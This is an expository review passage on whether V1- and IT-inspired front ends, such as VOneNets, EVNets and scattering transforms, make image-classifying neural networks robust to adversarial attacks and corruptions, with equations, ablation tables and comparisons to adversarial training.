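$$x_\theta=x\cos\theta+y\sin\theta,\qquad y_\theta=-x\sin\theta+y\cos\theta,\qquad \sigma_x=\frac{n_x}{f},\qquad \sigma_y=\frac{n_y}{f}$$

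The angle θ sets the orientation of the stripes and f their spatial frequency. The phase φ determines whether a bright stripe, a dark stripe or a boundary lies at the centre. The numbers n_x and n_y set the size of the patch, measured in stripe cycles. At f = 2 cycles per degree, the stripes repeat every 14 pixels, so n_x = 0.5 gives a σ_x of 7 pixels.

The model draws each filter's orientation, frequency and size at random from distributions measured in macaque V1, and its phase from a uniform distribution. Training does not change the filters. Image resolution limits the frequencies to 5.6 cycles per degree, or one cycle every 5 pixels. Each filter responds to only one of the three colours and is 25 pixels wide, compared with 7 in the first layer of ResNet50. The extra width lets the filters cover more than a tenfold range of sizes and frequencies, as V1 does. The filters move across the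 image in steps of four pixels, so each produces a map of 56 by 56 values.

In the second stage, 256 channels behave like simple cells and 256 like complex cells, the two classic types of V1 neuron. If ℓ_φ is the output of a filter with phase φ, the two responses are

$$s=\max(0,\ \ell_\varphi),\qquad c=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\ell_\varphi^2+\ell_{\varphi+\pi/2}^2}$$

A simple cell passes on its filter's positive outputs and replaces negative ones with zero. A complex cell combines the outputs of two copies of its filter whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart (a quadrature pair). If stripes that match the filter slide across the patch, the first copy's output varies as A cos ψ and the second's as A sin ψ, where ψ is the position of the stripes. The squares of these outputs add up to A², so the complex cell gives the same response wherever the stripes lie, while the simple cell outputs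 zero for half of each cycle.

The third stage adds neuronal noise. Because the variance of a V1 neuron's spike count is roughly equal to its mean, the model turns each response a into

$$r=a+\sqrt{a}\,\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,1)$$

The variance of the noise equals the mean response, so the amount of noise is realistic only if responses are on the scale of real spike counts. In a window of 25 milliseconds, the V1 neurons used for calibration fired an average of 0.324 spikes in response to an image and 0.073 without one, and the model rescales its units to match. A unit with a mean of 0.324 has a standard deviation of √0.324, or 0.57, which is larger than the signal. On about one pass in three, its output is lower than the average output of a unit at rest.

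The rest of the network can still recover the signal, because the noise in each unit is independent. The average of 100 units with the same mean of 0.324 would have a standard deviation of only 0.057. The amount of noise relative to the signal also depends on the window over which spikes are counted, and nobody knows what window the brain uses for V1. With a window of 200 milliseconds, the mean would be 1.38 spikes, larger than the standard deviation of 1.17. Dapello and colleagues tried several windows, found only small differences, and chose 25 milliseconds because shorter windows gave slightly more robustness.

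The transition layer comes after the noise. The VOneBlock produces 512 numbers at each position, but the next block of ResNet50 takes 64. The transition layer is a 1×1 convolution, so it computes 64 weighted sums of the 512 numbers at each position, using the same weights everywhere. Training adjusts these roughly 33,000 weights and everything after them, but does not change the filters or the noise. It uses labelled photographs as usual, with the noise switched on and without adversarial images or neural recordings. The noise stays on after training, so a VOneNet can give two different answers for the same photograph.

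The block predicts V1 responses well for such a simple model. It explained 37.5% of the explainable variance in the 102 neurons, more than any of the networks without adversarial training and about as much as those with it. An earlier Gabor bank with less carefully chosen parameters explained 29.6%. Barbulescu and Marques (2023), in *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*, compared the measured distributions with uniform ones and found that the measured ones also improve robustness to corrupted images.

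### Attacking a network with noise inside

Noise can make a network look more robust than it is. A white-box attacker follows the gradient, so if the gradient is random or missing, the attack may fail even though damaging perturbations exist. Several earlier defences relied on randomness and became much less effective once attackers averaged over it.

Dapello and colleagues therefore made sure that a gradient exists. Real spike counts are whole numbers, and a model that drew whole numbers from a Poisson distribution would give the attacker no usable gradient. This is why the VOneBlock adds continuous noise instead. The attacker can draw ε first and hold it fixed, which makes the output a smooth function of the response:

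$$\frac{dr}{da}=1+\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sqrt a}$$

For a unit with a mean of 0.324, this equals 1 + 0.88ε, which is negative when ε is below −1.14. This happens on about one pass in eight, and the gradient through the unit then has the wrong sign. The attacker therefore ran the network ten times at every step, with new noise each time, and followed the average gradient. Averaged over ten draws, the gradient through such a unit almost never has the wrong sign.

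The averaging made the attack stronger. At a budget of 1/255 under L∞, VOneResNet50, the VOneNet built from ResNet50, had 36.4% accuracy when the attacker used one pass per step and 30.3% when it used ten. Over all six attacks in the main test, its accuracy fell from 52.8% to 51.1%. Larger budgets eventually reduced its accuracy to zero, as expected if the attacker's gradients are informative.

All these attacks sent gradients back through the VOneBlock to the pixels. This matters for any defence that processes the image before passing it to an ordinary network. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) puts a fixed filter modelled on the retina's photoreceptors in front of several standard networks and reports large gains in robustness. In its basic version, though, no error signal passes from the network back into the filter.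 If the attack's gradients also stop there, some of the gain may arise because the attack doesn't account for the filter's effect.

### What the simulated V1 gained

The main test used 5,000 ImageNet photographs and six attacks. Each of the three norms had one attack at the earlier budget and one at four times that budget. Dapello and colleagues also measured accuracy on ImageNet-C, which contains photographs altered by 15 common types of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, each at five levels of severity.

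They compared VOneResNet50 with the original ResNet50 and two other defences. One was adversarial training with a budget of 4/255. The other was the best method at the time for corrupted images, which trains a network on the kind of random noise that causes the most errors and on photographs repainted in the styles of various artists.

| Network | White-box attacks | Corruptions | Average of the two | Clean images |
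|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 16.4% | 38.8% | 27.6% | 75.6% |
| with adversarial training | 52.3% | 32.3% | 42.3% | 62.4% |
| with noise and style training | 17.3% | 52.6% | 34.9% | 74.1% |
| VOneResNet50 | 51.1% | 40.0% | 45.6% | 71.7% |

The simulated V1 tripled accuracy under adversarial attack but lowered accuracy on clean images by about four points. Adversarial training did slightly better under attack, but it lowered accuracy on clean images by 13 points and made the network worse on corrupted ones. The simulated V1 also helped AlexNet and CORnet-S, a small network designed to resemble the ventral stream, so the benefit doesn't depend on one architecture.

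VOneResNet50 has the best average in the table but is not the best at either task, so its lead depends on weighting the two tasks equally and on the choice of attacks. The strongest L∞ attack changed each colour value by at most one step, the smallest change an ordinary image file can store. At four steps, the size of attack that the adversarially trained model was trained to withstand, VOneResNet50's accuracy was close to chance. It tolerated perturbations roughly four times as large as ResNet50 did, but ResNet50 fails at very small ones.

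The gain of 1.2 points on corruptions combines large gains and losses. Accuracy rose from 47.0% to 63.3% on pixelated images and from 26.1% to 35.7% on images blurred as if by frosted glass. It fell from 43.6% to 30.1% in fog and from 38.8% to 28.5% at low contrast. Fog and low contrast both weaken the filters' responses, which are then easily lost in the noise. A version without noise regained nearly all of the lost accuracy, which fits that explanation.

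### Adding the retina and the thalamus

The VOneBlock applies its filters directly to the pixels, but V1 receives a signal that the retina and the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), a relay in the thalamus, have already transformed. Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024) added these earlier steps in *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*. Their RetinaNet puts a simulated retina and LGN before an ordinary network, and their EVNet (Early Vision Network) also puts the VOneBlock between the simulated LGN and the network.

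They tested both on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 categories, with the noise removed from every model. ResNet18's average accuracy over the 15 corruptions was 22.0% on its own, 24.3% with the simulated V1, 24.7% with the simulated retina and 26.0% with both. The combined gain is close to the sum of the separate gains, so the two front ends have partly different effects. With VGG16, an older design, the simulated V1 alone added only half a point to a baseline of 16.8%, while both together added 3.6 points. The 2024 tests did not include adversarial attacks or a comparison with V1 recordings.

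A year later, Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025) scaled this up in *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, training EVNets on full ImageNet and restoring the noise. The new front end has two parallel pathways, named after two types of LGN cell. P cells have small receptive fields and compare colours, such as red against green, while M cells have larger fields and ignore colour.

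An image first goes through light adaptation, which subtracts the average brightness x̄ of the whole image and then divides by it:

$$x_{\text{LA}}=\frac{x-\bar x}{\bar x}$$

Doubling every pixel value also doubles x̄, so the result is unchanged. The network therefore receives the same signal from a scene in bright and dim light, as long as the light changes every pixel value by the same factor.

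Next come filters that subtract a broad average around each point from a narrow one at its centre. With d as the distance from the centre, the filter is

$$w(d)=e^{-d^2/r_c^2}-\frac{k_s}{k_c}\,e^{-d^2/r_s^2}$$

Here r_c and r_s are the radii of the centre and the surround, and k_s/k_c is the strength of the surround relative to the centre. The filter responds most where a small spot differs from its surroundings and smooths away the finest detail.

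Contrast normalisation then divides each filter output, D, by the typical size of the outputs nearby:

$$x_{\text{CN}}=\frac{D}{\big(c_{50}+\sqrt{D^2*w_{\text{CN}}}\,\big)^{n}}$$

The term under the root is a local average of D², and n controls the strength of the effect. The constant c₅₀ sets the contrast at which responses begin to level off. Its value is lower in the M pathway, so responses there level off at lower contrast, as they do in real M cells. The model then adds noise, scaled so that the total variance at the output of the VOneBlock still matches that of V1 neurons.

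Piper and colleagues set the constants by showing the model moving stripes and searching for values that would reproduce six average properties of real LGN cells. The match is good for some properties and poor for others. One poor match is in the P pathway, where the model's response grows with stimulus size only up to a radius of 0.094 degrees, compared with 0.236 degrees in the recordings.

The 2025 tests used twelve attacks, with L∞ budgets of up to 16/255, and added drawings, cartoons and other artistic versions of ImageNet objects. They also measured shape bias with images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People mostly identify such images by shape. A network's shape bias is the share of its answers that match the shape, counting only answers that match either the shape or the texture.

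| Measure | ResNet50 | VOneResNet50 | EVResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 75.4% | 72.9% | 70.4% |
| Twelve white-box attacks | 8.3% | 26.1% | 28.3% |
| L∞ attack at 1/255 | 0.4% | 30.4% | 38.8% |
| L∞ attack at 4/255 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| All corruptions | 38.8% | 40.4% | 41.9% |
| Weather corruptions | 36.1% | 32.6% | 30.6% |
| Drawings, cartoons and similar | 33.4% | 37.1% | 38.1% |
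| Shape bias | 18.8% | 31.6% | 48.9% |
| V1 neural predictivity | 0.271 | 0.375 | 0.364 |
| V1 response properties | 0.637 | 0.754 | 0.826 |

The simulated V1 provides most of the gain in robustness, and the subcortical stages add one or two points on each broad measure. The subcortical stages help most against attacks of intermediate strength. They make almost no difference against the weakest attacks, and at 4/255 both networks still fail on nearly every image. Accuracy on weather corruptions falls with each added stage, but the noise-free EVNet of 2024 handled fog and low contrast better than its base network, which again suggests that the noise causes the drop.

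Adversarial training is still the stronger defence over this wider range of attacks. An adversarially trained ResNet50 averaged 31.3%, more than either network in the table, but reached only 62.4% on clean images. When Piper and colleagues combined EVResNet50 with PRIME, a method that randomly distorts the training photographs, it scored 30.7% under attack and 72.0% on clean images. PRIME alone raised ResNet50's accuracy on corrupted images to 52.6%, and adding the EVNet front end increased it only to 53.2%. Under attack, the front end raised accuracy from 14.3% to 30.7%. For an engineer who can use training like PRIME, the main benefit of simulating early vision is therefore resistance to small adversarial perturbations.

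Clean accuracy fell more in compact networks, by 6.7 points in EfficientNet-B0 and 8.5 in CORnet-Z, although both became more robust. The Champalimaud Foundation's *Building an AI that “sees” like we do* (2025) reports that the institute that developed EVNets has begun a project to test whether they can handle medical scans from different manufacturers' machines.

### Whether the newer front end fits V1 better

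The last two rows of the table show that neural predictivity fell slightly when the subcortical stages were present, while the score for response properties rose clearly. Neural predictivity was measured on the same 102 neurons as in 2020.

This second test, also part of Brain-Score, fits no weights. It repeats classic physiology experiments on the model's units, for example by showing them increasingly large patches of stripes, and measures 22 properties of their responses. The score depends on how closely the distribution of each property across units matches the distribution physiologists found across V1 neurons.

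Most of the improvement was in receptive field size and surround suppression. Many V1 cells respond less when a patch of stripes grows beyond a certain size. A Gabor filter cannot reproduce this properly because it ignores everything outside its own small area of the image. Contrast normalisation divides the filter's response by activity in a wider area, so a large pattern reduces the response. The score for surround suppression rose from 0.373 to 0.614, still far from a perfect match. The predictivity test probably gives little credit for this improvement, since all its images are the same size. Piper and colleagues think unforeseen interactions between the modules probably caused the slight drops on some V1 tests, and they propose adapting the Gabor filters to their new input.

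EVResNet50 was more robust than VOneResNet50 but had lower neural predictivity, although the correlation across 30 networks would suggest that the two rise together. The differences are small, and the response properties changed in the expected direction. But an EVNet without its VOneBlock was almost as robust as the complete one, so these gains evidently don't require a close imitation of V1.

A V1-like first stage also doesn't ensure that the later stages become more like human vision. As a video plays, its pixels trace a path from frame to frame, and so does the activity in each layer of a network. Experiments on people suggest that the path in human vision is straighter than the one in the pixels. *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (Harrington, DuTell and colleagues, 2026) measured the average angle between successive steps of the path in many networks.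 Biologically inspired components straightened the path in the early layers, but the effect did not reliably last into the later ones. Adversarial training straightened it in the final layers of networks that recognise objects, often making it straighter than in the pixels.

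## What makes networks with a V1 front end robust

Unlike its base network, a VOneNet has fixed first filters that vary widely in size, both simple and complex cells, and noise that is always on. Any of these differences could make the network more robust for reasons that have little to do with V1. Dapello and colleagues therefore built six versions of VOneResNet50, each with one part of the VOneBlock removed or changed. They trained every version on ImageNet and repeated the tests with attacks and corruptions.

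### Removing one part at a time

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to the complete VOneResNet50. In the last row, the filters' properties come from uniform distributions over the biological range instead of the distributions that physiologists measured.

| Change to the VOneBlock | White-box attacks | Corruptions | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | −30.6 | +1.5 | +2.6 |
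| No complex cells | −4.5 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| No filters above 2 cycles per degree | −3.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |
| No simple cells | −2.0 | −4.8 | −2.1 |
| No filters below 2 cycles per degree | −1.6 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| Uniform filter distributions | +0.4 | −1.1 | −0.5 |

Most of the protection against attacks depends on the noise. Without it, accuracy under attack drops from 51.1% to 20.5%, only about four points above an ordinary ResNet50's. Complex cells help only under attack, while simple cells matter more for corrupted images.

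The measured filter distributions are the part of the block that relies most directly on recordings from macaques, but they made no measurable difference to accuracy under attack. Accuracy was 0.4 points higher without them, which is within the 0.8-point uncertainty from differences between training runs. The filters themselves may still be important, because the altered version kept Gabor filters with the same range of orientations, sizes and frequencies and changed only their proportions.

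### How noise protects a network

Noise improves robustness much less without the V1 filters. In VOneResNet50, adding noise after the filters raises the average score on attacks and corruptions by about 14.5 points. Dapello and colleagues added the same noise after the first block of an ordinary ResNet50, and the gain was less than half as large. The V1 filters without noise add only about 3.5 points, so the gain from filters and noise together is larger than the sum of their separate gains.

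Noise could make the attack less effective, and training with noise could make the later layers less sensitive to small changes. These effects were separated by training a VOneResNet50 with noise, then switching the noise off during both the attack and the final classification. More than half of the gain in robustness remained. A network without noise gives the attacker an exact gradient, so noisy gradients can't explain this part of the gain.

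Where the noise is added also matters. The rival defence of training on noisy and restyled photographs adds noise to the images, and it did little better than an ordinary ResNet50 under attack.

In a later study from the same laboratory, *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021) passed the same image through VOneResNet50 thousands of times. Because of the noise, each pass gives a slightly different pattern of activity inside the network, so one image produces a cloud of points. They did the same with attacked versions of the image, then trained a linear classifier to tell the two clouds apart. The weaker the attack, the more often the classifier failed. This suggests that after a weak attack, the later layers mostly receive activity that the clean image could also have produced, which training has already linked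 to the correct category.

A standard result about Gaussian noise makes this more precise. Let f(a) be the probability that the later layers give to the correct category when the front end's output is a. If the noise has standard deviation σ in every unit, the average probability over many passes is g(a) = E[f(a + σε)]. If an attack moves the front end's output by d, then

$$|g(a+d)-g(a)|\ \le\ \frac{\lVert d\rVert_2}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\ \approx\ 0.4\,\frac{\lVert d\rVert_2}{\sigma}$$

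Noise smooths the network's average response. However abruptly f changes, an attacker has to move the output by at least 1.25σ to lower the average probability from 0.9 to 0.4. This bound doesn't apply exactly to the VOneBlock, because its noise varies with the response.

The formula also suggests why noise and filters interact. An attacker can change only the pixels, so the protection depends on how much a small pixel change shifts the front end's output relative to the noise. During training, an ordinary first layer can develop filters whose outputs shift a lot in response to small pixel changes. The VOneBlock's filters are fixed, so training can't make them more sensitive. The removal experiments don't test this explanation directly.

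Noise can protect a network against attack, but it also makes different categories harder to tell apart. When Dapello, Feather and colleagues varied the noise in a small network with fixed Gabor filters, accuracy on clean images fell steadily as the noise increased. The effect on accuracy under attack was less simple, because too little noise gives no protection and too much hides the object.

The noise doesn't have to resemble that of real neurons. In one version of VOneResNet50, the researchers used plain Gaussian noise of a similar average size instead of noise that grows with a unit's response, and the network performed about as well on both clean and attacked images. Noise can also help a network that contains no model of V1. The researchers added Gaussian noise to a network that recognises spoken words, just after a stage that imitates the inner ear. At the best noise level they found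 by trial and error, this network was only slightly less robust than one with adversarial training.

Adversarial training seems to work differently from a V1 front end. The same study followed many perturbed versions of one image, each within 8/255 of the original, through the layers of several networks. The spread of these versions stayed about the same from layer to layer in an adversarially trained ResNet50, but grew in the VOneNets and in an ordinary ResNet50.

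Harrington and colleagues found a related difference with videos. In a VOneNet built from CORnet-S, the path traced by the network's responses from frame to frame became much more curved at the stage where noise is added. Because random noise would bend any path, they repeated the test without it. The path still became more curved after the V1 stage, whereas adversarial training usually straightens it by the final layers. Two networks can evidently resist the same attacks while processing images quite differently.

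### The same V1 fit with and without noise

Noise contributes more to robustness than any other part of the VOneBlock. Dapello and colleagues point out that VOneNets with and without noise differ greatly in robustness but explain V1 responses almost equally well. They conclude that the relation between V1 fit and robustness is far from resolved.

The scoring method helps explain the equal fit. The encoding model has to predict each neuron's average response over repeated showings of the same image, and averaging removes most of the variation that the noise imitates. A model therefore doesn't score higher for varying the way neurons do.

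Removing the noise from VOneResNet50 eliminates about 31 of the 35 points it gained under attack but barely changes its V1 predictivity. The experiment therefore doesn't show that better V1 predictivity makes a network robust, which weakens the argument that led to VOneNets.

Noise is a real property of V1, so the network with noise is still more like V1 in a way the score doesn't measure. But the results with plain Gaussian noise and with spoken words suggest that robustness doesn't require a close imitation of neuronal noise.

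### Replacing the simulated V1 with wavelets

If the biological details matter little, a front end without them should also make networks robust. *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness* (Su and Kempe, 2023) tested this with the scattering transform, a fixed sequence of filters that mathematicians designed without neural data.

The transform uses wavelets, which are small patches of waves much like Gabor filters, in a regular set of sizes and orientations. Let ψ_λ be a wavelet with size and orientation λ, φ a blurring filter, and ∗ the operation of sliding a filter across the image x. The transform computes three kinds of output:

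$$S_0=x*\varphi,\qquad S_1(\lambda)=|x*\psi_\lambda|*\varphi,\qquad S_2(\lambda,\lambda')=\big||x*\psi_\lambda|*\psi_{\lambda'}\big|*\varphi$$

S₀ is a blurred copy of the image. For S₁, the transform applies a wavelet, keeps the magnitude of the result but not its phase, and blurs it. Blurring loses information about where the wavelet responses were strong, and S₂ recovers some of it by applying a second wavelet before the blur. With two wavelet sizes and eight orientations, this gives 1 + 16 + 64 = 81 values per colour channel at each position, or 243 for all three channels.

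The transform cannot increase the L2 distance between two images, so it doesn't amplify a perturbation. In the formula above, this limits how far an attack can move the front end's output relative to the noise.

Su and Kempe put each front end before a small convolutional network and trained it on CIFAR10. They used an L∞ budget of 8/255, which is usual for this dataset. They ran 20 steps of projected gradient descent, averaging ten noisy gradients at each step, and also ran AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. In the table, σ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise.

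| Defence | Clean images | Projected gradient descent | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOneBlock with neuronal noise | 58.7% | 9.5% | 27.6% |
| VOneBlock without noise | 64.4% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Random fixed filters with neuronal noise | 68.3% | 0.1% | 11.3% |
| Scattering with Gaussian noise, σ = 0.1 | 56.3% | 20.7% | 39.8% |
| Scattering with Gaussian noise, σ = 0.2 | 46.1% | 24.8% | 39.9% |
| Scattering without noise | 76.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
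| Adversarial training | 58.1% | 31.5% | 26.2% |

Under projected gradient descent attacks, the VOneBlock's accuracy is about 10%, the same as random guessing among ten categories. Scattering with noise does much better, though still worse than adversarial training. The fairest comparison is between networks with similar accuracy on clean images, and the scattering network thatqualifies is the one with σ = 0.1. Its accuracy under attack is 20.7%, about twice the VOneBlock's and two thirds of the adversarially trained network's.

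The result also confirms that noise and filters work together. The VOneBlock without noise, and random filters with noise, both fail almost completely.

The scattering front end is closer to V1 than the paper's title suggests. Apart from a constant factor, the first step of S₁ is the same calculation that the VOneBlock uses for a complex cell. The front end therefore keeps the basic design of oriented filters and complex cells but leaves out the simple cells, the measured distributions and the neuronal noise. It is good evidence that these details are unnecessary for robustness, but not that V1's general design is irrelevant.

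Su and Kempe also tried plain Gaussian noise in the VOneBlock, and accuracy under projected gradient descent fell to almost zero. This seems to contradict the 2021 finding that plain noise works just as well as neuronal noise, but their plain noise was weaker. It had a standard deviation of at most 0.35, while the neuronal noise, by the formula they give, has a standard deviation of at least 0.76, even in a unit with no response. The drop in accuracy may therefore show only that the block needs more noise, not that it needs a particular kind.

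The results are also weak evidence of how VOneNets perform on large photographs. CIFAR10 images are only 32 pixels wide, and Su and Kempe used the VOneBlock's default settings, which its designers chose for images of 224 pixels. Their network also has just three convolutional layers. The failure at a large perturbation budget is unsurprising, though, because VOneResNet50 was already close to chance on ImageNet at 4/255.

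### Why AutoAttack gives higher scores

AutoAttack combines several attacks, so a defence that blocks one of them must still withstand the others. It should therefore lower a network's accuracy at least as much as ordinary projected gradient descent does. This holds for the adversarially trained network, but every noisy network is more accurate under AutoAttack than under projected gradient descent, by 18 points for the VOneBlock.

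Measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on the true value, so the lower of two figures for the same perturbation budget is the better estimate. AutoAttack gave the higher figure, so it must have missed many damaging perturbations. Judged by AutoAttack alone, the VOneBlock would rank slightly above adversarial training.

Su and Kempe used the version of AutoAttack for randomised defences, which averages several gradients, but it was still too weak, possibly because its main attacks adjust their step size according to whether the loss has been rising. Noise can make the loss rise or fall by chance, so the attacks may adjust their steps wrongly.

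*A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (Boytsov, 2025) reported an even larger gap for another randomised defence, which adds a trainable front end to classifiers and combines several of the resulting networks at random. With adversarially trained classifiers, the defence's accuracy on CIFAR10 at 8/255 was 90.8% under AutoAttack but only 18.2% under an attack designed for it.

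The figures for projected gradient descent are also only upper limits, since an attacker who averaged more than ten gradients might reduce the 24.8% for scattering further. For VOneNets, the test with the noise switched off is more reassuring than a high score under any attack on the noisy network, because it avoids noisy gradients.

### Whether the measured filters matter

Barbulescu and Marques argue that the exact mixture of filters in V1 matters. They trained two versions of a VOneNet based on ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, both without noise. One drew its filter properties from the distributions measured in V1, and the other drew them from uniform distributions. Averaged over the 15 types of corruption, accuracy was 23.9% with the measured distributions and 21.8% with the uniform ones. The ordinary ResNet18 reached 22.1%, so the uniform filters were slightly worse than no V1 front end. The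 measured distributions did better than the uniform ones on every type of corruption.

The difference was traced to a small group of filters. In real V1, cells that prefer very fine stripes usually have receptive fields that cover more stripe cycles. The uniform version lacks this link and includes many filters that are both very fine and very small. These filters respond strongly, so they greatly influence the later layers. The later layers gave similar weights to similar filters in both versions, which suggests that the difference came from the mixture of filters rather than from how the rest of the network used them.

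This finding is compatible with the removal experiments on ImageNet, because Barbulescu and Marques tested corruptions, not adversarial attacks. In the ImageNet experiments, uniform distributions also lowered accuracy on corrupted images by 1.1 points, almost all of the 1.2 points that the VOneBlock had gained over ResNet50. Both studies therefore suggest that V1's filter statistics help with corrupted images. Only the ImageNet experiments compared the two distributions under attack, and they found no difference.

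How much the filters help also depends on the rest of the network. In 2024 tests by Piper and colleagues, the simulated V1 helped VGG16 much less than it helped ResNet18. They suggest that some networks may combine better with such a front end than others.

Other properties of V1 may be more useful than the filter statistics. Mohammed (2025) reports that surround modulation, in which activity around a cell's receptive field changes its response, improves adversarial robustness. His network computes this modulation from the image's features and doesn't use a fixed bank of Gabor filters.

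### Robustness as a cause of V1 fit

The correlation between V1 fit and robustness could also arise because making a network robust makes it more like V1. Kong and colleagues provide direct evidence for this by comparing pairs of networks with the same architecture, one trained adversarially and one not. Because the architecture was the same, adversarial training must have caused the better V1 fit, and the improvement held for a wide range of training budgets.

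Kong and colleagues also compared 40 networks, 14 of which had some form of robust training. Robustness and V1 fit had a correlation of 0.77, close to the 0.85 that Dapello and colleagues found with different neurons and a slightly different set of networks.

Robustness and V1 fit might have a common cause. One candidate is spatial frequency preference, because robust networks rely less on very fine stripes, which makes them more like V1. Across the 40 networks, similarity to V1's frequency preferences had a correlation of 0.54 with robustness and 0.66 with V1 fit. If this similarity were the only link between robustness and V1 fit, we would expect a correlation between them of about 0.36 (0.54 × 0.66). The actual correlation is more than twice as large, so frequency preferences, at least as Kong and colleagues measured them, are probably only part of the explanation.

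The removal experiments also suggest that ignoring fine detail is not enough to make a network robust. Removing a VOneNet's high-frequency filters lowered its accuracy under attack by 3.8 points. Its accuracy on clean images also fell, by 4.7 points, so the drop under attack may reflect poorer recognition in general. Kong and colleagues themselves doubt that smoothing the input would be enough.

Another possible explanation is that the whole response is smooth, meaning that small changes to an image produce only small changes in activity. The theory about how V1's activity spreads over its principal components links smoothness to the variance of the nth component falling at least as fast as 1/n. Nassar, Sokol and Harris (*On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, 2020) trained networks to have this pattern and found that they became more robust to adversarial attacks. This is stronger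 evidence than a correlation because they changed the pattern directly. But according to Kong and colleagues, the tests used only a small set of handwritten digits. Across Kong and colleagues' own 40 networks, the rate at which the variance fell correlated only weakly with robustness (0.36), and even this correlation depended on the regression method they used to choose each network's V1-like layer.

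If smoothness is the common cause of V1 fit and robustness, it would account for several of the results. Adversarial training would improve V1 fit by making responses smoother. Noise would make the later layers smoother without changing the average responses that the V1 score measures, which would explain how two VOneNets can have the same V1 fit but very different robustness. A change that improves V1 fit without making the network smoother would probably not help against attacks.

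*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) argues that the robustness of networks trained with neural data may also be separate from their reliance on particular spatial frequencies.

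## Fit to IT and robustness, together and apart

Adding a simulated V1 to a network can make it much more robust while hardly changing its V1 score. A link between fit and robustness is more plausible in IT, because IT activity underlies recognition and an attack has to change what the network recognises. To look for this link, some researchers have trained networks to imitate IT and then attacked them. Others have attacked IT neurons by altering images to change the neurons' responses.

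### Training networks to imitate the brain

In 2022, Joel Dapello, James DiCarlo and their collaborators trained a network both to classify images and to make the activity in one of its layers as similar as possible to recordings from monkey IT. According to MIT News' *When computer vision works more like a brain*, they compared it with a network of similar size trained without neural data. The layer fitted to IT matched it better, as expected, and also better matched IT in a second monkey whose recordings were not used in training, even for new images. The network's behaviour also became more human, in that it tended to succeed on the images that people classify correctly and fail on those they get wrong. It also classified more images correctly under adversarial attack, although stronger attacks still fooled it.

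In *Bridging Artificial and Primate Vision*, Djambazovska (2023) trained a network's late features on large sets of IT recordings and found the same combination. The network matched IT better, including in animals left out of the training, and became more robust to adversarial attacks and other image changes. This confirmation is only partly independent, because Kohitij Kar, a member of the 2022 team, co-supervised some of the work and supplied neural data.

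These experiments are better evidence than a correlation across networks, because the researchers changed the fit to IT and then measured robustness. But any second training goal, even one unrelated to the brain, might stop a network from relying on fragile features.

Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*, tested this possibility with brain scans of people. Their main data came from one volunteer who had viewed 9,841 photographs in a scanner. That is far too few to train a classifier, so they first trained a surrogate for each of seven visual regions, a ResNet18 that predicts the region's response to any image. They then trained a second ResNet18 to classify ImageNet photographs from 50 categories while also reproducing the surrogate's predictions:

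$$\min_{\theta_1,\theta_2,\theta_3}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\ell\big(f^{t}_{\theta_2}(z_i),\,y_i\big)+\alpha\,\big\lVert f^{n}_{\theta_3}(z_i)-g_\phi(x_i)\big\rVert_2^2\Big],\qquad z_i=f^{s}_{\theta_1}(x_i)$$

Here z_i is the activity that the network's shared layers f^s produce for image x_i. One output layer, f^t, turns z_i into a category, and another, f^n, turns it into a predicted brain response. ℓ is the usual classification loss, and the second term compares the predicted brain response with the surrogate's response g_φ(x_i). The constant α sets the weight of the neural goal. Both terms depend on z_i, so the neural goal changes the features that the classifier uses.

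All seven guided networks withstood attacks better than the controls, and guidance from later regions helped more. V1 and V2 gave similar, fairly small gains, V4 gave a larger gain, and regions further forward gave larger gains still. The largest came from TO, a temporal-occipital region. The order was the same under several other attacks, including AutoAttack, and when the researchers reused the networks' features to caption photographs.

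The controls had no guidance, guidance from an untrained surrogate, or guidance from the V1 or TO surrogate's response to the wrong image. All were about equally easy to fool, so adding a second goal is not enough, even when its targets have the statistics of brain activity. The targets have to carry information about the image. It is less clear whether that information has to come from a brain, since no control used correctly matched targets from another good source, such as a second classifier.

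The ordering of the regions is the best evidence that the brain data matter, but it has weaknesses. TO also had the cleanest scans and the most accurate surrogate, which Shao and colleagues acknowledge could explain its lead. TO is best known for its sensitivity to motion, so its lead is surprising if the benefit comes from object recognition. The main comparison divides each network's accuracy under attack by its accuracy on clean images, so it would not show any loss of clean accuracy.

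Guidance also made the networks' outputs change more gradually as the image changed, consistent with the idea that smoothness connects brain fit and robustness. To check whether smoothness was the whole explanation, the researchers trained other networks with strong penalties on large weights, which also makes outputs smoother. The guided networks resisted perturbations computed on an ordinary, unguided network better than equally smooth networks trained with these penalties. But perturbations made for one network tend to work on others that resemble it, and the guided networks' internal activity resembled the ordinary network's less. Part of their advantage may therefore come from this difference and not from being harder to attack directly.

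### Robustness without a preference for coarse detail

*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* tested whether brain guidance protects the same networks simply by making them rely on coarse structure and ignore fine detail. An attack limited to small changes concentrates them where the network is most sensitive, so the researchers broke down successful perturbations by spatial frequency to profile which frequencies each network relies on.

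Networks guided by later regions relied more on very low frequencies, below 3.5 cycles per image (more than 64 pixels per cycle). Across the guided and control networks, this reliance had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the gain in robustness. The correlation was higher, 0.98, for reliance on a middle band of 28 to 56 cycles per image. Earlier work named this band the "human channel" because noise in it impairs people's object recognition most. Networks that relied more on the finest detail, above 56 cycles per image, tended to be less robust.

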